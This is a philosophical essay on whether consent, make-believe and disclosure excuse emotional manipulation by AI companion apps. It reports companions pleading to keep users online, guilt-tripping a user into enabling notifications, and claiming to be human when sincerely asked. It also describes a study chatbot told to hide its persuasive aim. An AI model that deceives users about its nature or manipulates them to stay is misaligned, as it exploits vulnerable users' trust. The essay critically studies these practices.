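Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with whether manipulation is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she argued in 2005 that manipulation does not take away people's choices, since the manipulator usually relies on their making one. She also denied that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Courtship is her main example. Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, describes how people at the start of a romance wear their best clothes, take something for their nerves and tell carefully selected stories about themselves. A frank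 list of their faults would often end the romance. Strudler adds that the pretence must concern minor things that people expect, which rules out hiding a criminal record or a plan to commit bigamy.

Renzo accepts Buss's point about choice. In his example, Al plants evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, and Bianca decides to kill Clint to save the people nearby. She would have made the same decision if an optical illusion had misled her, so Al has not damaged her ability to decide. Renzo still thinks it matters that Al misled her on purpose, because some or all of her liability then passes to Al. The point about courtship is also open to dispute. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* argues that some seduction is presumptively immoral even when it involves no force or fraud and takes no advantage of anyone's desperation.

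If Buss is right, much of what companions do may be acceptable because people would accept it on reflection, but that is different from having consented to it. The reasons for accepting a little manipulation in courtship also apply only partly to an app. Two people on a date both put on a front and hope to be liked, and the front wears off as they get to know each other. A companion can keep up its charm indefinitely, and the company behind it isn't trying to find out whether Ana and the companion are suited to each other. On reflection, she might accept its compliments but not its farewells.

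Consent is less able to remove some of the other wrongs that philosophers have found in manipulation. Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation is wrong because it sets up unfair terms of social exchange. People who are short of money often agree to unfair wages, and the wages remain unfair. On Noggle's Mistake Account, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, and agreeing to an influence that leads to a mistake doesn't make the mistake any better. Premise 5 is therefore too strong as a general claim. Consent can remove the wrong of overriding someone's claim or imposing an end on them, but probably not the wrong of unfairness or harm.

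### Agreeing to be deceived

There is also an argument that nobody can consent to deception, which Strudler traces to the Kantian philosophers Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard. On this argument, consent must be informed, so a man who wants permission to lie about whether it is raining must first reveal whether it is, and then his lie can't work. Strudler replies that people can agree to a group of statements without knowing which are false. For example, a friend might ask permission to tell one lie in the next five minutes and then make many statements. In the parlour game Liar, Liar, players score points by telling convincing lies about their own lives, and a player who complained halfway through about being lied to would look ridiculous.

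Ana can likewise agree that a character will sometimes play on her feelings, even though she won't know when. She then can't judge each occasion in advance, so her other protections matter more. Several familiar practices depend on this kind of advance agreement, and they protect people in different ways.

People who buy tickets for a magic show are paying to be fooled. The conjurer directs their eyes to the wrong hand and tells them that the hat is empty. This is acceptable because they want the effect for its own sake, and because nothing outside the theatre depends on the false belief. A stage pickpocket, for example, gives the watch back. If the performer used the same tricks to convince a widow that her husband was speaking through him, and charged her for further sittings, her wish to be amazed would not excuse him.

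Companion apps share the first feature, since many users come for the feeling itself. They share the second only when the effect stays within the chat. In case B it doesn't, because Ana loses an hour of sleep.

In a 1968 *Harvard Business Review* essay, Albert Carr defended something close to an argument from consent for business. The argument is that negotiation is a game whose rules allow lies, and anyone who plays agrees to the rules. Strudler thinks the conclusion is partly right but that consent is the wrong explanation. In his example, Puritanical Paolo sits down at a poker table after announcing that bluffing is immoral and that he does not consent to it. The other players laugh and bluff anyway, and they seem to do nothing wrong.

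Strudler argues that the bluffing is acceptable because Paolo has assumed a risk. People assume a risk when they knowingly and voluntarily expose themselves to it and when it is fair to make them bear it. Paolo meets both conditions, because it would be unfair to expect the others to change their game for him. Ida, a factory worker, injures herself after switching off a safety device. She knew the danger, but if the device was very easy to switch off and a better one was feasible, it is unfair to make her bear the risk. Strudler makes a similar exception for naive negotiators, who do not know that the other side may lie about the worst price it would accept.

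This may be a better argument for companion companies than the one from consent. They could say that everyone knows what these apps are like, and that anyone who installs one accepts the risk of an emotional goodbye. But this argument has trouble meeting the fairness condition. Poker without bluffing would be a different game, whereas a companion that says "Sleep well" is still a companion, and the company could easily make that change. Poker players can also bluff in return, but Ana has no way to use guilt on the company.

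Some deception is unacceptable even in poker. *Honour among thieves*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a player called Mountain Mike who attacked an opponent over a lie that broke no formal rule. Parmer makes the same point about sport, where referees penalise faked injuries and spectators criticise constant taunting. Calling something a game therefore does not show which tricks its players have accepted.

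A smoker who visits a hypnotist asks for an influence that is supposed to work without much deliberation. The smoker has chosen the result, the hypnotist works towards it, and the session ends. None of this depends on the technique being gentle or transparent. *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* (Cave, 2014) describes a scene from a book about pickup artists in which a man demonstrates his "Speed Seduction" on a waitress. He asks her questions that bring back feelings of attraction, then ties those feelings to his own gestures. He may be using much the same skills as the hypnotist, but the waitress never asked him to influence her.

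A companion that helps an anxious user calm down at night at her request resembles the hypnotist. But if the hypnotist slipped in a suggestion to book ten more appointments, the smoker's consent to hypnosis would not cover it, and case C is similar.

**Deception in research.** Some psychology experiments fail if the subjects know what the experimenters are testing. In 2004, the bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed a compromise they called authorised deception. Researchers tell volunteers before they enrol that the description of the study is inaccurate in some respects, and promise to explain everything afterwards. An ethics committee checks that the volunteers have received a true account of the risks. The volunteers don't know what the deception is, but they have agreed to be deceived. Mandava and Millum note that the ethics of deceiving subjects about a study's purpose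 or methods is still disputed.

A companion company could copy the first step with a sentence on its sign-up page, such as "Some characters will try to persuade you to stay." The other steps would be harder to copy. The volunteer can rely on a committee with no stake in the results, and the final explanation lets her object once she knows what happened. Ana would normally have neither. If the company told her after a month which lines it had used to keep her online, and how long they had worked, her decision to continue would count for much more as consent.

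In negotiated power exchange, sexual partners agree that one will dominate the other. They decide beforehand what is off limits and choose a safeword that stops everything. It has to be a word that would not otherwise come up, because "no" and "stop" may be part of the scene. Afterwards the partners look after each other, which practitioners call aftercare.

*Virtual Intelligence and the Perfect Mate*, a Substack essay by chorrocks, says that these safeguards presuppose two people who can each refuse. The essay criticises a user who dominates an AI persona she wrote herself, because she decides both when it consents and when it refuses. In Ana's case, the user is the one being influenced, and she can consent. But she has no partner who notices that she is upset, decides that the scene has gone too far, and is accountable if he carries on.

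Software could provide part of this with a fixed phrase that makes the program drop the character and say a plain goodbye. Without such a phrase, Ana's "goodnight" is ambiguous, because in a story about a jealous lover it is also his cue to plead. She can always close the app, as a submissive partner can usually walk out of the room, but a safeword lets a person end the scene without storming out. People may put off withdrawing if they can do it only by being abrupt with someone they are fond of.

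### How far Ana's permission extends

In each of these practices, permission covers some acts but not others that look very similar. Gibert thinks this is a problem for anyone who explains why some manipulation is permissible by saying that the person manipulated has waived their claim against it. A negotiator may flatter a counterpart, but may not bring up a shameful secret to throw him off balance. Gibert argues that if the counterpart had given permission to make his reasoning worse, both tactics should be legitimate. She finds it mysterious that he could have waived his claim so selectively.

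Parmer replies that all waivers are selective. If he lets someone into his house and they break down the door, he can complain about the damage but not about trespass. In the same way, the negotiator can complain about his privacy but not about manipulation. In case B, this would mean that Ana can no longer complain about manipulation, though she might have other complaints.

That conclusion relies on settled conventions. Parmer argues that people who join a practice such as boxing or Monopoly give up certain claims under its rules, which exist because they make some shared good possible. He admits that someone still has to work out which claims people give up in each practice. Boxing has a rulebook and a referee, but companion apps are recent, and users talk to them in private, each with their own idea of the arrangement. There is therefore much less agreement about what a user accepts by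 requesting "a jealous boyfriend" than about what a boxer accepts by stepping into a ring.

Strudler gives another reason for reading such permissions narrowly. In his example, someone desperate for a lift asks Marcello to drive them, knowing that he sometimes drives drunk but hoping he is sober tonight. Marcello is drunk, and he crashes. The passenger knew this was possible, but agreed only to the ride, not to the drunkenness. Similarly, Ana may suspect that companion apps use emotional appeals to keep users, and still have agreed only to the romance.

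The company may use the line to keep Ana as a customer, but that profit motive alone probably does not take the line outside what she agreed to. Purpose does sometimes limit consent, as when a patient undresses for a diagnosis and not for the doctor's curiosity. But a waiter's friendliness also serves the restaurant's profits, and customers who know this do not feel wronged.

It matters more whether the motive changes what the app does. A lover written to serve the story would plead with Ana to stay when the plot called for it, and on some nights he would let her go. A lover tuned to keep users would plead whenever she tried to leave, perhaps more intensely in the week her subscription was due for renewal. Ana asked for the first, so if the app gives her the second, she has not agreed to what it is doing, even if every line is in character.

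It also matters who receives the permission. Ana may type "be as jealous as you like" to her lover, but if he is only software, he has no duties she could release him from. The company is the party that could wrong her. Strudler holds that consent requires an attempt to communicate it, though he notes that some philosophers disagree. A line of dialogue probably doesn't communicate anything to the company. A settings page that names the company and describes what it will do is a much better way to ask for consent.

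The confusion benefits the company, because Ana opens up to the character as she might to a man who loved her, and what she permits him is in practice available to a firm with investors and possibly advertisers. Permission given to one party also doesn't pass automatically to another. If Ana gives a neighbour her spare key, that doesn't entitle him to sell it. Similarly, if a new owner buys the app and adjusts its characters to keep people online longer, the company can't rely on what she asked for under the previous owner.

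### Consent that the manipulation itself produced

Suppose in the sixth week Ana's lover asks her to switch on notifications so he can tell her when he misses her. She doesn't want them, but he sounds so hurt that she agrees. The company now has a record of her consent to more emotional appeals, which it obtained through an emotional appeal. If this consent made the first appeal acceptable, any manipulation would be acceptable as long as it got the person to consent.

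How damaging this is depends on the kind of manipulation. Mandava and Millum distinguish deceiving people from playing on their motives. A seller who says that a broken bicycle is in perfect shape gets no valid consent to the sale, because the buyer does not understand what she is buying. In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum separate what the person asking for consent must disclose from what the person giving it must understand. If the company misleads Ana about what the notifications are for, her agreement is invalid because the company has failed to disclose what it should.

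Mandava and Millum argue that consent can still be valid when the manipulation plays on a person's motives. In their example, a Hare Krishna member gives a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. She has no wish to support the group, but she feels bad about walking off with the flower, so she pays. She knows what the money is for and could still leave, so they conclude that her consent to the donation can be valid, even though the member has wronged her. They think her consent would be invalid if the pressure left her no reasonable alternative, as when an armed robber threatens a cashier.

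By that standard, Ana's consent to the notifications may well be valid, and the company may send them until she turns them off. But she did not consent to the hurt tone that got her to agree, and her consent to the notifications does not excuse it afterward. Mandava and Millum say that this sort of manipulation makes a person's decision less rational "without his consent". Someone could therefore agree to the pressure beforehand, like the runner who wants her friend to shame her, as long as the pressure itself did not produce the agreement.

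The objection should not cover every earlier influence. Advertising, loneliness and a friend's enthusiasm may all have led Ana to install the app, and hardly any decision would count as consent if it had to be free of such causes. Her choice of a jealous character on the first day was not circular, because no character had yet said anything to her. A company that wants to rely on later agreements could ask for them in its own voice, outside the story and when she isn't trying to leave.

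In *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari raise a more general doubt about whether people can meaningfully consent to a relationship with an AI when for many of them "the alternative is nothing at all". Having only one option does not normally invalidate consent, since patients can consent to the only operation that would save them. But their surgeon did not cause the illness. If months of evenings with the app are part of the reason Ana has nobody else to talk to, the company can't treat her lack of alternatives as bad luck.

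## Roleplay as shared make-believe

In case A, the lover begs Ana's character not to leave, and nobody has reason to object, because Ana wrote the quarrel and is enjoying it. A defender of companion apps could say the same of the rest of the romance. Ana is using the app to make up a story, she knows it is a story, and the lover's pleading manipulates her no more than Iago manipulates the audience. This is probably the best defence of the consenting user, because it explains how someone can know what a chatbot is and still care about it.

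### Feelings without belief

Caring about a chatbot can look like a sign of confusion. If Ana feels guilty about leaving her chatbot lover, perhaps she believes at some level that there is someone to leave. Then Premise 2 of the argument from consent, that users know what influence they will be under, would be false for her, no matter how often she had read that he is software.

The philosopher Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) presents a theory of fiction that starts from children's games. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to chatbots, and mentions children who play doctor with a cup for a stethoscope. The cup is a prop, an object that makes certain things true in the game. When a child holds it to a teddy bear's chest, the doctor in the game is listening to the bear's heart, and a player who says "that's only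 a cup" has stopped playing. Walton calls such truths fictional, meaning that the players are supposed to imagine them. Novels are props too. The text of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* makes it fictional that Prince Myshkin has epilepsy, and it would make no sense to read the book and deny it.

Walton explains feelings in the same way. A hiker who mistakes a rubber snake for a real one is afraid because of what she believes. Someone watching a horror film about snakes may be just as tense while believing that the cinema is safe, because the fear comes from imagining. Walton calls the filmgoer's fear a quasi-emotion. It differs from ordinary fear in its cause and need not be weaker. Philosophers still argue about whether such feelings are genuine emotions and whether it is rational to have them. The defence of the consenting user depends only on their occurring without false beliefs, as they do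 when people cry at films they know are fictional.

### Users who pretend

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats the text on the screen as a prop that helps users imagine the chatbot as a fictional character. The text can serve as a prop even if nobody meant it. Walton had earlier discussed cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story about three bears, and he thought people could laugh and cry over the story while knowing it had no author.

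Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist. It repeated patients' statements and asked how they felt about them. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that even a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

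Mallory thinks Weizenbaum's secretary was pretending when she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA. If she had really believed the program was a person, she should also have believed she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. Nothing in the story suggests either. People want privacy when they write about their relationships, whether a person or a program will answer. Mallory admits that, unlike Weizenbaum, he wasn't there.

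Many users describe themselves in much the same way. Voinea and colleagues quote Ayrin, a 28-year-old who set up ChatGPT as a possessive boyfriend called Leo. "I don't actually believe he's real," she said, but she added that his effects on her life were real. Another woman compared her chatbot romance to reading romance novels. A bereaved user whose chatbot imitated a dead man said, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him."

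In *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026), Tom Roberts makes a related point about how people treat chatbots. According to the University of Exeter, he sees chatbots as characters like those in films and books. People confide in them for months, but as Neuroscience News reports, they have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off, and they don't worry that it is lonely while they are away. This would be callous if they believed the character was real. The Replika user who worried about how the companion would manage alone is an exception to Roberts's account.

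If Mallory and Roberts are broadly right, Ana understands her situation about as well as a theatregoer does, and calling her deluded would be condescending. Unlike a theatregoer, she can also change the plot. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) reports a view, based on a claim by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, that such an illusion need not be an ethical problem when users know about it and take part for entertainment.

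Mallory argues that pretence is a likelier explanation than delusion on a huge scale, but he grants that some people really are mistaken. Others may be unsure or drift between the two. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) discusses a user named Brooks, who came to believe what a ChatGPT character called Lawrence said, although its plots were familiar from science fiction. When Brooks confronted it, the chatbot agreed that "a lot of what we built was simulated". Brooks had the text of a story but no fictional frame, which is the shared understanding that what is said is part of a story and not meant as true. Ana has a much better claim to that frame because she chose a jealous lover from the start.

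### How a chat differs from a novel or a game

Voinea and colleagues accept that chatbots are fictional characters but argue the medium matters. They compare novels, video games and chatbots along four dimensions.

| Dimension | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's control | Complete until publication, then very little | Sets the rules and story, and can update them | Sets the first personality and its limits, and can monitor and change it afterwards |
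| The fictional world | Fixed | Partly fixed | Adapts to each user as the chat goes on |
| The user's part | Interprets the story | Makes choices within the rules | Helps to write the story |
| Shape of the experience | Separate sittings with natural stopping points | Often levels or missions, sometimes a continuous world | Potentially continuous, at any hour |

Some of these differences help the consenting user. Readers must accept the hero as written, whereas Ana can tell her lover to be less jealous. A co-author doesn't know what the other contributor will add, though. Ayrin had written Leo's personality herself, but the chatbot gave him two other lovers.

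Being able to reply also lets Ana act on her feelings. A reader who pities Myshkin can't warn or comfort him, but Ana can comfort her lover by typing one more message. Her actions are props in the game because they make things true in the story. If she closes the app, it becomes fictional that she has walked out on him. The filmgoer stays in her seat because she knows that the snakes can't reach her. Ana knows that nobody will be lonely, but within the story she can be kind to him only by staying up. Walton's theory therefore explains how she could lose an hour of sleep because of a pretence without being deluded.

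Voinea and colleagues call chatbot fiction "leaky". Chapter headings and loading screens mark books and games as fiction, but a companion's messages arrive in a window that looks like a chat with a friend. The character remembers past conversations and comments on the user's actual day. It may say that it missed the user yesterday, which draws on the ordinary expectation that people return affection. They presume that companies designed this leakiness on purpose, but they infer this from commercial incentives, and some of the leakiness would probably arise in any fluent chatbot.

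*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of companion users, gives examples of leaky fiction. Some companions invented experiences as if they lived in the same world as the user. One told a participant that it didn't want her merely to believe in its existence; its existence was "simply the truth". Ordinary fiction can also be presented as fact. The film *Fargo* opens with a statement that it is a true story, and some viewers believe it. That mistake has almost no consequences for them, but a user who decides that her AI lover exists has a new reason to feel guilty about leaving him.

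### Responsibility for foreseeable harm

Voinea and colleagues argue that companies are more responsible for a story when their customers help to write it. They start from a modest duty of care, which requires people to avoid contributing to harm that they could prevent and that a reasonably prudent person could foresee.

After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of suicides among young men who identified with its hero. Goethe couldn't watch his readers or alter the copies they owned. Game developers can see patterns in how people play, and they can release updates. A chatbot company can monitor individual conversations and change a character while the user is still attached to it. For example, when Replika's chatbots were sexually harassing users, the company reduced the chatbots' capacity for erotic roleplay. A company is responsible if it can foresee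 that type of harm and do something about it, even if it can't predict which user will be harmed and didn't write the harmful line.

This argument barely depends on consent, which is one of its strengths. People ride roller coasters to be frightened, but the operator still has to maintain the brakes. Similarly, Ana's wish for a dramatic romance doesn't release the company from checking how the drama affects its users.

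The argument from a duty to prevent harm is less helpful when a user loses only an hour's sleep. She may still have a complaint about how the app kept her chatting, but that complaint is about manipulation, which the duty barely covers. Some of the proposed remedies would also spoil the story for people who chose it. Voinea and colleagues suggest removing first-person language and limiting memory, but a character who can't say "I" would be unconvincing as a lover. Their suggestion that apps show users how long and how often they chat would not disrupt the fiction. The monitoring they recommend would reduce users' privacy, because the company, or at least its software, would read their intimate messages.

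### Pretence and self-deception

In *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, a reply to the fictionalists in *Philosophical Psychology*, Friend and Goffin (2025) agree that the comparison with fiction offers insight but deny that it resolves the ethical concerns, which they list as emotional dependency, exploitation, loss of autonomy and delusion. Pretence is a good answer to the concern about delusion but a much weaker one to the other three, because people can become dependent on a game without mistaking it for real life, and a company can exploit a player who knows all the rules.

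Walton's rock suggests a further reason. If Ana could enjoy a story that nobody wrote, her pretending doesn't depend on anyone else's conduct and so can't justify it. If a gift shop owner had carved the cracks to draw lonely walkers to the shop, their enjoyment would be just as innocent, but we would still want to know what the owner was doing to them. The make-believe defence describes the user's state of mind, so it doesn't answer a charge of manipulation against the company.

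A user can also be somewhere between pretending and believing. In *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked by a chatbot?*, Kaczmarek imagines a man who has been chatting with an AI girlfriend for days. He knows she is a bot, but he lets her simulated adoration win him over to some extent, and he feels less lonely and more attractive. Kaczmarek thinks the man may be breaking a prima facie duty (one that other considerations can outweigh) to try not to be wrong about himself and the world.

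This is a mild wrong, and Kaczmarek says it very rarely deserves condemnation. How much blame it deserves depends on the person's autonomy and abilities, the reasons for the self-deception, and its likely consequences. She adds that the man may be justified in telling himself he shouldn't settle for a simulation, but other people may have no right to tell him so if the simulation relieves his loneliness.

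A fictionalist could reply that he is only pretending, and Kaczmarek doesn't assume that every such user deceives himself. One way to tell whether he is pretending is to look at what he concludes from the chat. Readers can enjoy a novel in which the hero adores the heroine without concluding that they are attractive themselves. If the man concludes that he is attractive because a program built to admire its users has admired him, he is treating something that was true only in the story as true in real life.

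Even then, he has mainly wronged himself, and his lapse doesn't give the company permission to profit from it. Kaczmarek discusses another man, who knows he is chatting with a bot. Its makers designed its displays of feeling to get him to buy the premium version or reveal sensitive data. She calls the bot undoubtedly deceptive, even though he knows what it is.

### Manipulating a character and manipulating Ana

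In Shakespeare's play, Iago manipulates Othello, and the audience chooses to watch. Roleplay can likewise show one character manipulating another. A system can also use a character to manipulate its user, and the words on the screen may be the same. The simplest way to tell these apart is to ask whose decision would have to change for the manipulation to succeed, a character's or the user's.

In case A, "Don't go, I'll be so lonely" works if Ana's character takes off her coat. Ana decides that as an author, perhaps by asking which ending makes the better scene. If her character slams the door instead, the chat continues and Ana's evening is unaffected. In case B, the woman saying goodnight in the story is Ana herself, so the lover has no separate character to persuade, and the line works only if Ana stays online when she has work in the morning.

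Leaving a fiction is different from making a move in it. Defenders of the app could say that case B is still a story, and that Ana can write "she kisses him and leaves" and go to bed, as many users surely do. But if an actor followed a spectator to the cloakroom and begged her, in character, to come back for the late show, she would not feel bound to treat it as part of the play, even if she had loved his performance.

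By the same test, case A is not always innocent. A system tuned for long sessions could introduce a new crisis whenever Ana's scene was about to end, so that the lovers never made up or parted. It would be influencing her decision about when to stop without ever addressing her directly. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers for a similar reason, but they write the same chapter endings for every reader, and the book eventually ends.

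Case A also becomes less clear when Ana's character is barely different from Ana herself. Suppose she has told the app about her real friend Marta, and in the quarrel the lover says that Marta is only using her. His jealousy is fictional, but Marta is real, and Ana may be cooler towards her the next day. Fiction often mixes the invented with the real, and people reasonably learn facts from it, as when a viewer in Mallory's example comes to believe from *Fargo* that Fargo is in North Dakota. Roberts warns that likeable AI characters may persuade people of things that are false or unethical, because the characters also talk about the real world. Ana's agreement to a jealous character covers his jealousy, but it is hard to see how it could cover a false claim about a real person.

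The character also cannot take responsibility for what the system does. If the lover apologises the next day for keeping Ana up, she can enjoy the scene. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) doubts that make-believe works for apologies even as well as Mallory thinks it works for information. A user can check a fact that a chatbot supplies, but the company has not apologised for anything and could repeat last night's plea this evening.

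### "Are you human?"

In November 2026, Andelka Phillips, a law scholar at the University of Leicester, asked characters on five companion services whether they were human. She published the answers in *The Ticker Tape* (2026). On Character.AI, a time traveller said "Yes, I am", and Oscar Wilde replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". A time traveller on Kindroid said "I am, mostly". One Nastia character said it was "not quite human", while another claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". A Nomi companion said it definitely thought it was human. Pi answered that it was an AI, and added that it was "here with you, fully present".

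Whether such an answer is a lie depends partly on what counts as an assertion. People who assert a claim put it forward as true, so that others can rely on it, and people who lie assert something they believe is false. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" only pretends to assert it. Mallory cites the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument that sincere assertion requires the ability to choose to be insincere, which a machine lacks. If Williams was right about machines, and his argument still applies to current chatbots, none of these characters lied.

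Even if a character can't lie, the company behind it can still mislead people. A shop that plays a recording saying "all our staff are qualified" when they are not has misled its customers, although the recording can't lie. Similarly, a company is responsible for the false answer if it sets up a character to say "yes" to people who sincerely want to know, or finds out that the character does so and leaves it alone.

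Whether an in-character answer misleads the user depends on what she is asking. Walton distinguishes make-believe in which the players care about the story from make-believe that they use to learn about the prop, the real object used in the game. Children who pretend a couch is a fire engine care about the fire engine, while a student who pictures Italy as a boot wants to know where Crotone is. Suppose Ana, playing a detective, asks the chatbot's character, a suspect who may be an android, whether he is human. If she is asking within the story, "yes" is a pretended answer to a pretended question. If she wants to know what is producing the messages, she is asking about the prop, and the same "yes" misleads her.

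Oscar Wilde's answer is the easiest to accept as pretence, because he died in 1900 and Character.AI tells its users that everything its characters say is made up. His death wouldn't be enough by itself, since a living person could be typing his lines, but the notice gives the user a true answer outside the story. The time travellers' replies can also count as play, at least where the app makes the real answer easy to find.

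The second Nastia character is much harder to excuse. It introduced its claim with "To answer straight-up", as people do when they stop joking, and then asked what had made Phillips wonder. This would have the same effect as a lie on a user who sincerely wanted to know. The Nomi companion did little better. When Phillips asked whether anyone on the platform was an AI, which is a question about the product, it replied that it couldn't say whether it was truly an AI or a sophisticated program that mimicked human behaviour. Pi's answer shows that a companion can admit to being an AI without becoming cold.

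These are single exchanges, so they show that such answers occur but not how often. *RealityTest* (2026) measured how often 17 text models said they were AI when people asked directly, and found rates from 8% to 92%. Low rates can occur without companies intending them. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, found that just giving a model a name, a sex and an age could reduce disclosure from almost 100% to under 50% in most of the text models they tested. Both studies counted evasive replies as failures to disclose, so a low rate doesn't mean a model usually claimed to be human.

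This matters even for Ana, who already knows the answer, because people who are certain rarely ask sincerely. *RealityTest* uses the term "consensual immersion" for companionship and roleplay that people enter knowing they are using an AI, and notes that this awareness may fade. The evidence for fading is thin, since only 7 of the 356 classified reports of uncertainty came from such chats. Still, if Ana did ask in earnest after six weeks, she would no longer have the knowledge that the argument from consent depends on. A company can't defend its influence over her by saying she knows she is talking to an AI if it also lets its character deny this when she asks.

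Gausen and colleagues propose that a chatbot should always answer truthfully when directly asked whether it is human or an AI, but may stay in character for questions about its role, such as "Are you my girlfriend?" This would interrupt Ana's android scene, but the chatbot could keep the interruption small by adding a short true statement in brackets before the suspect's line. Spoiling one line of dialogue is much less harmful than misleading someone who has lost track of what she is talking to. Gausen and colleagues rejected using a fixed safe phrase instead, partly because inexperienced users wouldn't know it.

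Their rule would miss many people who are unsure. In *RealityTest*, 784 participants from 49 countries wrote or spoke what they would say to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. They asked directly in only 31% of the responses. In others, they asked personal questions, such as whether the speaker was married, or requested a video call. A companion that treated the marriage question as one about its role could reply that it had been married for six years.

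The rule also omits the most important question in case B. When the lover says he will be lonely, Ana might type "Will you really?" She isn't asking whether he is human. Within the story, the answer to her question is obviously yes, but if she is asking sincerely, a "yes" gives her the false belief that would make her guilt seem appropriate. The app could step out of the story for one sentence to say that it produces nothing while she is away, then let him say goodnight.

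## What a user must know for consent to be informed

Premise 2 of the argument from consent is that users know what influence they will be under. Ana knows that her lover is software, and the company may have told her so when she signed up. Telling users that they are talking to an AI is identity disclosure. Intent disclosure means telling them what the company has set the AI up to make them think, feel or do. Susser and colleagues' hidden-influence account requires something closer to intent disclosure.

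### Attachment without mistaken identity

For *Digital Companionship* (2026), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users who had spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot for at least a month, then interviewed 15 people from each group. Most of the Replika users they interviewed felt a bond as strong as their bonds with people, or stronger, yet many held back from treating the companion as a person. The researchers call this "bounded personhood". A 52-year-old man described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her, but he was "not ready" to believe that she really had thoughts and emotions. A young ChatGPT user doubted that the chatbot was alive but hesitated to delete the app because that would feel like "killing it".

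*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) uses an earlier author's term, "dual consciousness", for knowing that a chatbot cannot care while feeling cared for. Users in other studies describe the same experience. A participant in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) spoke of being moved to tears by something that "may not be real", and a Reddit user quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him."

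One explanation, which Smith and colleagues take from earlier work, is that people first respond to these chats automatically, as they would to a human. They then reflect that they are talking to a machine, which can weaken the feeling. Lonely people may skip this reflection. Many of Manoli and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that the chat felt real at the time but stopped feeling real when they thought about it. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* instead interprets some of this ambivalence as make-believe, following Mallory. Each explanation may fit some users. A user who is pretending can stop whenever she likes, but one who has stopped reflecting may need a reminder that she is talking to a machine.

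Some users know that their companion is an AI and still believe that someone is there. In Manoli and colleagues' survey, 27.7% of Replika users thought that some AI was already sentient, meaning that it could have good and bad experiences, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. About half of the Replika users they interviewed credited their companion with genuine humanlike qualities. These people already know they are talking to an AI, so an AI label would not change their view of what an AI is. Their view also gives them a further reason to stay when a character says he will be lonely. They would learn more from being told that the app produces nothing while they are away.

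Users can also know that a companion is a program and still misjudge where its behaviour comes from. One woman had nightmares after her Replika produced a scene of sexualised violence, but she excused the companion because the words came from "programming they don't control". A user in *My Boyfriend is AI* described a companion built on Claude, Anthropic's model, as having to choose in every conversation between being an assistant and being "my husband who is AI". *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) notes the same tension between knowing a chatbot is programmed and attributing intentions to it. If Ana wonders whether her lover has an ulterior motive, she may look for it in his character and not consider the company's motives.

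These were mostly heavy users who volunteered to talk about their companions, so the percentages may not hold for everyone. But the studies consistently show that attachment does not depend on mistaking the chatbot for a human. For most users, premise 2 is true if "influence" means only "an AI". Experiments can test whether knowing more than that makes a difference.

### An experiment on stating the aim

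*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared identity disclosure with intent disclosure. In July 2026, the researchers recruited 1,500 British adults and asked each to rate one of 60 policy proposals. Each participant then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the proposal, and rated the proposal again. The researchers presented the chat as campaign outreach and instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that persuasion was its goal.

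Every participant used the same chatbot, and the system running it had no information about which group a participant was in. The groups differed only in the page surrounding the chatbot.

| Group | What participants saw | Participants | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | A plain chat window | 509 | 12.6 |
| Identity disclosure | An "AI generated" label before the chat and a banner during it | 494 | 13.1 |
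| Intent disclosure | The same label, plus the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal | 497 | 6.3 |

The label made practically no difference to persuasion. Because a small study can miss a real difference, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test. Before collecting any data, they decided to treat an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible. They were able to reject both the hypothesis that the label reduced persuasion by at least that much and the hypothesis that it increased it by at least that much. After adjusting for people's starting attitudes and the policy issue, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. An effect of a point or two is still possible, but a large one is very unlikely.

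This is probably because the label told people something they already knew. When asked whom they had talked with, 98–99% of participants in every group said an AI chatbot, including the group that had seen no label. Almost 30% of that group wrongly remembered seeing one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two earlier experiments that fit this result. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with an AI changed people's minds about equally whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

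Intent disclosure cut the effect roughly in half. The difference from the label group was 6.83 points (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26), and the estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60 issues. Participants who had read the instructions argued back more in their heads, felt colder towards the chatbot and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no disclosure, so the smaller effect was not due to them leaving early.

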